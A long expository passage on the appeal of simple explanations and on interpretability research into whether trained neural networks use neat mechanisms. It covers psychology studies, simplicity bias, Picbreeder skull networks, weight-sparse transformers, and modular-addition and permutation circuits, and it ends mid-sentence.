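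Later studies found little support for a related claim, that pictures of brains make articles about research more persuasive. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported this effect in 2008, but Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with the same materials, combined them with the original data and concluded that the pictures had little or no influence. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students across four experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings but that adding brain images had no further effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, point out that people sometimes cite Weisberg's 2008 study as evidence that brain images persuade, although its participants saw no images.

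Väth and colleagues got a different result in a classroom. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about known facts, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one averaged close to zero with or without neuroscience. Ratings varied so much between yearly classes that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, so the original study's samples of 22 students and 48 experts may have been too small.

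Väth and colleagues then ran an online study with 430 people, using all 18 of the original findings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in most earlier work. But expertise didn't reliably help people tell good explanations from bad ones, and even some experienced neuroscientists highly rated explanations that only restated the finding. Training in a field may therefore protect people against irrelevant jargon without making them good judges of explanations in general.

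### When people prefer more causes

People don't always favour the explanation with the fewest parts. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation. Participants preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two to explain two separate effects, as with the alien diseases. The preference was modest when the causes explained a single effect, and with a third causal arrangement people preferred the complex explanation.

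Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found that people preferred explanations of everyday events that cited more causes. They suggested that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's commentary on the work, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, offers the less surprising reason that people have learned such events usually have several causes.

People also tend to judge an explanation's simplicity by how many of its causes are left unexplained, rather than by its total number of causes. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* gives the example of Chris, who is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would be one cause, whereas insomnia and a poor appetite would be two. If depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation would have three causes, but only the depression would be unexplained. By that count,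 the forty rules would seem much simpler if a single fact about the filter's training accounted for all of them.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, propose that people, as rules of thumb, take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. This resembles the trade-off in MacKay's formula, except that people judge both sides by how simple or complex the explanation looks. Someone who takes complexity as a sign of good fit could be impressed by forty rules without checking that they reach 99%.

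### Processing fluency

Many psychologists think processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in, is one cause of several of these effects. Bloem-Reddy used this theory to explain why people find simple and symmetric things beautiful. It can also explain why such things seem true, because people treat the pleasant feeling of ease as information about what they are judging.

According to the theory, people discount the feeling when they notice its source. A very plain pattern is easy to process, but viewers can tell that it's easy because it is plain, so they don't find it especially beautiful. If the same is true of explanations, researchers may be less likely to mistake an explanation's appeal for evidence when they ask whether it appeals to them because it is short or because it resembles one they already know.

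Fluency explains the symmetric sums result well. It explains the alien diseases result less obviously, where the difficulty of one calculation seems to account for most of the effect. It fits the irrelevant neuroscience result worst, because an extra sentence about the frontal lobe gives readers more to take in. Hopkins and colleagues attribute that result to a general preference for explanations in terms of smaller or more fundamental things. So bad explanations probably satisfy people for several reasons, and making an explanation harder to read wouldn't remove them all.

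Relying on fluency can also be reasonable. Johnson and colleagues note that simple explanations generally have higher prior probability, and when the diseases were equally common, the single-disease explanation was 15 times as likely as the alternative. Someone with little time and no better information does well to trust a cue that is usually right. In Reber's experiment, trusting symmetry could not help people, because symmetry had nothing to do with whether the sums were correct. When Lombrozo gave students the probability they needed, most rightly stopped relying on simplicity.

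The defence depends on how often the cue is right in a particular field. For neural networks, researchers could measure this by rating explanations for neatness before testing them, then comparing how the neat and messy ones did on new inputs and under interventions. Without this comparison, a researcher's feeling that an explanation is right mostly reflects her experience with other subjects, such as physics, or programming, where people often write code to be easy to understand.

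### Neurons that seemed to mean one thing

An early case from interpretability shows that people can still accept a neat label after looking carefully at the evidence. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. To find out what one of its neurons represents, a researcher can run many sentences through the model, collect those that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common.

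In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at which sentences from several datasets activated individual neurons most strongly. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme, so the neuron seemed to represent a single, simple concept. But in another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could share a quite different theme. The same was true of directions in BERT's activations.

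Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small share of the sentences people could write. The message filter could produce a similar illusion. A neuron's top examples might all name ingredients when the messages come from a chemistry forum, but all give quantities when they come from a cookery site.

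The top sentences in each dataset did share a theme. The mistake was to assume that the theme would hold for other text, and a clear theme gives a researcher little reason to keep looking. Anyone who labels a feature from its strongest examples in one dataset can make the same mistake, even though BERT is now a very old model and researchers more often label features than single neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing such labels on several datasets. A stricter check is to give the label to someone who hasn't seen the examples and ask them to predict which new sentences will activate the feature. Wrong explanations can pass technical tests, but this check would have caught many of the BERT labels, because someone using a theme found in one dataset would have predicted the wrong sentences in another.

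## Whether training gives neural networks simple mechanisms

Researchers who trust neat explanations will seldom go wrong if trained networks usually work in neat ways. There is good evidence that training favours simple functions, where a network's function is the output it gives for every input. But a very untidy mechanism can produce a simple function, so this evidence doesn't establish that the mechanisms are simple too.

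### Why random weights favour simple functions

An untrained neural network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a random one.

A neuron with two on/off inputs is small enough to check completely. Suppose it outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is greater than zero, and no otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them make the neuron always output no. When c is −1, for example, it always outputs no unless both weights are 1. Another four settings make it always output yes, and the remaining 11 each give a different function, such as "yes if both inputs are on". The two simplest functions, always no and always yes, therefore take up 16 of the 27 settings.

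The number of possible settings grows quickly. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* goes through all of the roughly 16.8 million settings of a neuron with seven inputs and eight possible values for each parameter. For networks with many layers, researchers sample settings at random instead.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied the map from each setting of a network's weights to the function it computes. They argued that, for many kinds of network, the highest probability a function can have should fall exponentially as its estimated Kolmogorov complexity rises. Johnston and colleagues use the same kind of bound for the shapes that evolution produces, with similar reasoning. A simple function usually leaves many of the weights free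 to vary, so many settings produce it.

Training adjusts the weights rather than drawing them at random, but the bias toward simple functions seems to remain. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) considers an extreme alternative to training, which is to guess random weights until the network fits its data. If a share p of all settings fits, this takes 1/p guesses on average, which may be few when the target function is simple. Ordinary training is much more efficient, yet earlier comparisons found that it arrives at particular functions about as often as random guessing would.

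### Measurements on small networks and images

Mingard and colleagues measured the bias toward simple functions, and then weakened it, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks had ten layers, seven on/off inputs and a yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. To estimate a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in a row and measured how far a compression method could shorten the list.

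They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so picking functions at random would almost always give a complex one. But when the weights had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit. The two effects cancelled, and the networks were about equally likely to produce functions of any complexity.

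A slightly weaker bias toward simplicity would make complex functions much more likely as a group. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), where K is the complexity in bits, functions with 100 extra bits of complexity would together be about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by raising the standard deviation of the weights to 8. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the networks mostly produced them.

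The team trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and choosing among them at random gave results no better than chance. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes than the others when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased networks also tended to learn functions simpler than the target, so a researcher could be right that a network follows a neat rule even if that rule doesn't correctly describe the task.

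A similar pattern appeared with images of handwritten digits and with small photographs. Networks with more widely spread initial weights made more errors on new images, and the advantage of the stronger bias shrank when the team replaced some correct labels with wrong ones. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is less direct. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

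Sterkenburg questions how objective this kind of simplicity is, since any method that a computer can run must rely on a particular computable measure of description length. Mingard and colleagues had already noted that other complexity measures give similar results, so their findings don't depend on the one they chose. The bias towards simplicity does depend on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks that researchers built to favour complex functions. It also describes work on transformers, whose bias towards simplicity is so strong that they fail to learn the right function from some specially constructed noisy data.

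Engineers often strengthen the bias toward simplicity by penalising large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that this penalty is a strong preference for functions that a short program can compute. But the theory concerns the smallest weights that could perform the task, and training may stop far from them.

### Many untidy ways to compute a simple function

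All these measurements concern functions, so they would support neat explanations of mechanisms only if simple functions usually had simple mechanisms. The argument about random weights gives some reason to doubt that. Of the 12 settings that make the two-input neuron always output no, only two have both weights at zero. In the other ten, at least one input has a nonzero weight but never changes the output. Random weights tend to produce the simple function because so many settings compute it, and most of those settings include unnecessary computation.

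Larger networks have more room to compute a simple function in a complicated way. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x, but a network could contain a third that adds ReLU(x − 5) and a fourth that subtracts it, without changing the output. A researcher who knew only that the function was simple would have no reason to expect two neurons rather than four.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

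*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same picture but were found in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose favourites, and the site made new pictures by randomly altering the networks that drew the favourites. The networks started small and occasionally gained a neuron or connection. Visitors could continue from pictures others published, and one line of breeding produced a picture of a skull.

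Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Researchers can draw any neuron's activations in the same way, and the drawing shows everything that neuron does.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then built a second network with the same layers and kinds of neuron but random starting weights. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make it reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the first network's.

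The two networks looked very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and continued through later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output was symmetric, and many neurons showed fine patterns that looked little like a skull. When the team changed single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, but the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

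Kumar and colleagues call the untidy kind of mechanism a fractured entangled representation and the tidy kind a unified factored representation. The untidy kind is fractured because separate parts do what one part could do, such as drawing the two sides of a face, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas the trained network did not separate the stem from the body.

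The trained network might look disorderly only because its tidy parts don't line up with individual neurons. To check, the team looked for patterns across many neurons at once and changed many weights together, but the network still looked disorderly. Networks that used only ReLU neurons also looked disorderly.

A tidy mechanism may take longer to describe than an untidy one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate part for moving the jaw, because a single still picture doesn't require one. Including that part would make the description longer, but it would be useful to someone who wants to edit the picture.

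### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery explains the difference. Picbreeder visitors found symmetry long before anyone had bred a skull, so later pictures inherited it, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. But the methods also differed in that people guided Picbreeder's search and its networks grew during the search. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the Picbreeder algorithm had to reproduce particular pictures without human guidance, and its networks were larger than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

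*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models judging the images in place of human visitors. The network behind one of the resulting skulls was much less fractured than the trained one, but it didn't have neat, separate parts for the eyes or mouth. The comparison is less exact because this skull was a different picture from the original. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find orderly solutions, though only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns, so disorder is common in these experiments but not inevitable.

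The experiments are also very small. The original study analysed three pictures, and each network had to learn only one, with every pixel available during training. A network could memorise the two halves of a skull separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that training a network on many skulls might lead it to represent symmetry once and reuse it, and that modern designs such as transformers might behave differently.

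For large models, their evidence is mostly indirect. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same with an ape's. They take this as a sign that the model has separate procedures for the two hands. That is possible, but training data with few unusual ape hands could cause the same failure in a model with a fairly simple mechanism.

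*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that tidier networks retain more of what they have learned when they learn something new. This may be a good reason to build such networks, but it gives no reason to think that existing ones are tidy.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make language models simple from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discouraged the models from spreading one concept over many neurons.

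To measure neatness, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

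The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there, which determines which closing mark the model produces.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and expected the model to close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. When they tested this, the full model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unfamiliar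 error deserves more confidence than one that merely looks simple, though in this case the circuit's simplicity made the prediction easy to work out.

To achieve this neatness, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Leo Gao, who led the work, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity,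 and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost".

### Neat circuits that the full model does not use

The search for small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. Drori then invented a nonsense task, where the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for a sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten components.

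Nobody had trained the model to do the nonsense task. The search succeeded because removing components changes what the remaining ones do, and with enough components to choose from, the search can find a subset that behaves in a way the full model doesn't. Some components changed what they responded to. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names once the search had removed the parts around it.

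Another test used sentences about two people, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. During the search, the two people were always a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. In 77 of Drori's 100 runs, the search found a circuit that did well on these sentences. When both people were the same sex, many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun, while the full model still got 81% right. The circuits were small and easy to read, but they used a rule that the full model didn't follow.

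Drori switched components off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, which may give more faithful circuits. But using averages also led to much larger circuits, with about 100 components for choosing a pronoun. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues found that removing their circuits badly damaged performance, but acknowledged that the circuits did not fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. If a method searches for the smallest circuit that works, the result's small size is not independent evidence that the model uses that circuit.

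### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model may be weak evidence of how a dense model works. The skull networks show that two networks can give the same outputs through different mechanisms, and sparse training is designed to push a network towards one kind of mechanism. Finding a nine-connection circuit after removing 99.9% of the connections shows that such a circuit can do the task, but not whether dense models do it the same way.

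Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that dense models use mechanisms similar to those in sparse ones. A sparse and a dense model agree about as closely as two dense models do on which parts of a text are hard to predict, and both kinds have trouble with long lists. These findings concern only the models' behaviour, though. In a more direct test, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The sparse model can therefore help researchers find signals that matter in the dense one, but these two tests don't show that the dense model follows the same steps from beginning to end.

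Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from dense models and sparse models, which had 75% of their weights set to zero. The models had about 416 million parameters and learned to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. When compared as groups of connections, the circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The overlap looked much higher when Sheng and Fu compared lists of the most important attention heads, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. Researchers therefore can't assume that a neat circuit found in a sparse model is also in the dense one, though the two models may still use the same algorithm, since networks can carry out the same steps in different places.

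Another experiment shows how a simple mechanism might be hidden inside a messy one. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron to be active at a time. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained a smaller dense layer to reproduce what one of the sparse layers did, and found that each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

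In this case, a simple explanation of the dense layer would be largely right, even though its neurons look jumbled when examined one by one. But Korznikov and colleagues built in the simple mechanism by starting from a sparse model. Their experiment shows that superposition can make a simple mechanism look jumbled, but leaves open how often this happens in models that weren't derived from a simple original.

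Individual weights also seem easier to interpret in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But dense models may be less disorderly than researchers have assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons of ordinary language models describe their computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into a few active features. A sparse description can still be hard to understand, but this result holds without special training to make the models simpler.

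Sparse models are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart of a large model on one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less work than trying to explain everything the model does. For the message filter, a team could look in the sparse counterpart for a simple rule about explosives, then change the corresponding signals in the real filter to see whether its decisions change as the rule predicts. The search might find nothing simple, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

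## Small networks trained on modular addition and permutations

Researchers can test a network that adds two numbers below 113 on all 12,769 possible pairs, whereas they could never test a message filter on every possible message. Such networks are also small enough to examine every weight, and mathematicians understand the tasks completely. If researchers can fully confirm a neat explanation of any network, it should be one of these. Yet three teams that studied nearly identical networks explained them in three different ways.

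### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition starts again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock has modulus 12, so five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers with modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs, because it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the test pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

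Nanda and colleagues worked out the method behind the improvement, which other researchers later named the Clock. On a 12-hour dial, it would add 9 and 5 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Read off the hour at 60°, which is 2.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It combines the angles A and B with formulas that many people learn at school:

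cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

These formulas require the network to multiply one input by the other. An attention head can do this because it scales the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the input.

The network scores every candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. The score for a candidate with angle C is cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 when C is the correct angle. On the 12-hour dial, the hours on either side of the correct one score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. The network solves this by using several dials at once. Suppose a second dial moves 150° per hour. The two neighbouring hours score −0.87 on it, which cancels their scores on the first dial. When the network adds the scores from both dials, the correct hour gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1. The real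 network used five dials, each with its own step size, or frequency.

The evidence for the Clock was unusually good. A formula with only the five frequencies reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (a measure of error that also penalises low confidence in correct answers) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. That suggests the remaining 5% was mostly noise. But any correct formula for addition would have a low loss, so the evidence from inside the network matters more. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing other frequencies did not increase it.

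The training setup also gave a local reason, of the kind Sober asks for, to expect a simple mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, and the Clock needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The Clock formed gradually, well before the test results improved, and the penalty then removed the memorised answers. Without this penalty or a similar restriction, the networks only memorised.

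### The Pizza algorithm

Researchers have since reported a version of the Clock in language models, but even small networks trained only to add don't always use it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight. These heads couldn't multiply one input by another, but the networks still learned to add perfectly.

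These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they then find the point halfway between the two inputs. On the 12-hour dial, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock again. Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
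|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 420° = 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 420° = 60° | none | 0 |

Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. To find the right slices, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. At 30°, for example, the first expression gives 0.37 and the second 0.5. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in Olah's example. The trained networks used a somewhat more complicated version of this trick.

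The weakness of the Pizza shows in the last row of the table. The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the dial, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although those add up to 12 and not 2. With modulus 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their midpoints are very close to the centre. The score for a candidate is therefore

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

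Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas by keeping one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula reproduced about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had only the Clock formula might have thought 75% was a fairly good fit with some noise. The network also failed where the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle, it got only 33% of the sums right, and none when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, which fail at different input differences, it got 91% right. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

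Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input to see when each method appears. Networks mostly learned the Pizza when little dependence was allowed and mostly learned the Clock when a lot was, with a sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition to the Clock required more dependence. Some networks may use both methods at once, on different circles.

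The Clock and the Pizza are elegant, but they may describe only a minority of the networks. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion for circles was strict, so some of the others may have had slightly imperfect ones. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

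### One remainder algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum with modulus 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers with the first remainder are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those with the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. So one can add with modulus 91 by doing two easier sums, with moduli 7 and 13, and finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

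This works because 91 is 7 × 13. But 59 and 113 are prime, so they cannot be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version instead. Take a neuron whose response rises and falls six times between 0 and 59, with one peak at 0. It also responds strongly to 10, 20, 39 and 49, which lie near other evenly spaced peaks. These inputs are almost a list of numbers with the same remainder, which they call an approximate coset. Neurons with one frequency narrow the answer down to such a list, and the correct answer is where the lists for several frequencies overlap.

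Using a simplified model, McCracken and colleagues predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus n. With one choice of settings, using more than ln n frequencies gives at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by about 16% of the maximum score. For a modulus of 113, ln n is about 4.7, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Other settings give quite different numbers, so this match is only suggestive. The logarithmic growth is better supported, because it held in experiments with moduli ranging from single digits to several thousand.

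McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with the waves that fitted them best. Multilayer perceptrons with up to four layers still gave perfect answers across a wide range of training settings. For transformers with more than one layer, they needed a more complicated formula in the later layers. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, as one would expect from the Chinese remainder theorem.

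The unification explains why networks with different designs contain similar wave-shaped neurons and use only a few frequencies. It leaves out how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the difference to implementing one search algorithm with different data structures. But someone who knew only the shared algorithm could not predict that a Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, or that it loses accuracy when a researcher keeps only three circles.

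The definition of an approximate coset is also very broad. McCracken and colleagues note that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and that the proof is simple because they chose such a powerful definition. As with MacKay's flexible hypotheses, fitting such a broad definition is weak evidence. Results that could have turned out differently, such as the logarithmic growth and the preference for exact divisors, are stronger evidence.

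McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks with a single hidden layer learn about n/2 frequencies when they receive the numbers in raw form, but far fewer when they can also learn how to represent the numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats the Clock and the Pizza as different routes to the same result, but describes them geometrically, as ways of mapping a doughnut-shaped surface (all pairs of points on two circles) onto one circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why particular frequencies emerge in training by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some frequencies an advantage.

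### Permutations as matrices

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one and then another always gives one of the same 120. The order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group if combining any two gives another member and every operation can be undone. The turns of a clock hand also form a group, so modular addition and combining permutations are the same kind of task. The networks in the next three studies take two permutations of five objects as input and predict which of the 120 permutations results from combining them. They have one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention heads.

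Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can describe a permutation of five objects, with a 1 in row 3, column 2 if the object in place 2 moves to place 3. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one permutation after the other. A system that assigns matrices to the members of a group in this way is called a representation.

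In the method that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs and multiplies the two matrices. It then tests each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes that candidate. If the candidate is correct, everything ends up where it started. The network detects this from the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. With the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace counts how many objects are back in their original places, so the correct answer scores 5 and no other candidate scores more than 3.

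This account unifies a lot. It applies to every finite group, and the Clock is the special case for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues also had evidence from inside a network, which seemed to use two representations. One was a 4 × 4 version of the grids above, and the other was the sign, a single number that is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest reduced the loss by 70%.

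Networks trained from different random starting points learned different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that studying one network was not enough to know the details of another. They still thought all the networks followed the same general method. They did not explain how ReLU neurons, which never multiply one input by another, could multiply matrices.

### Permutations as cosets

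Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets.

Of the 120 permutations, 24 leave the object in place 1 where it is. These form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Another 24 move that object to place 2, another 24 to place 3, and so on. These five sets are cosets of the subgroup.

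A single neuron can use cosets to test one fact about the answer, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first permutation moves this object to some middle place. The second takes an object from some place and moves it to place 1. If those two places are the same, the object goes all the way from 5 to 1. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron receives these numbers:

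| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves the object from 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation moves an object from this place to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the places match. For instance, if the first permutation moves the object to place 2 and the second takes an object from place 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. A positive total activates the neuron, which rules out every answer that takes the object from place 5 to place 1. A negative total also rules out these answers, but ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the answer.

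Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best described its inputs. Over 99.2% of the neurons concentrated on cosets, meaning their inputs varied less within the cosets than overall. That is a lenient criterion, but for most of these neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. When they removed the neurons that didn't meet the criterion from the 128 five-object networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

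They also changed the networks in ways that the coset account makes predictions about:

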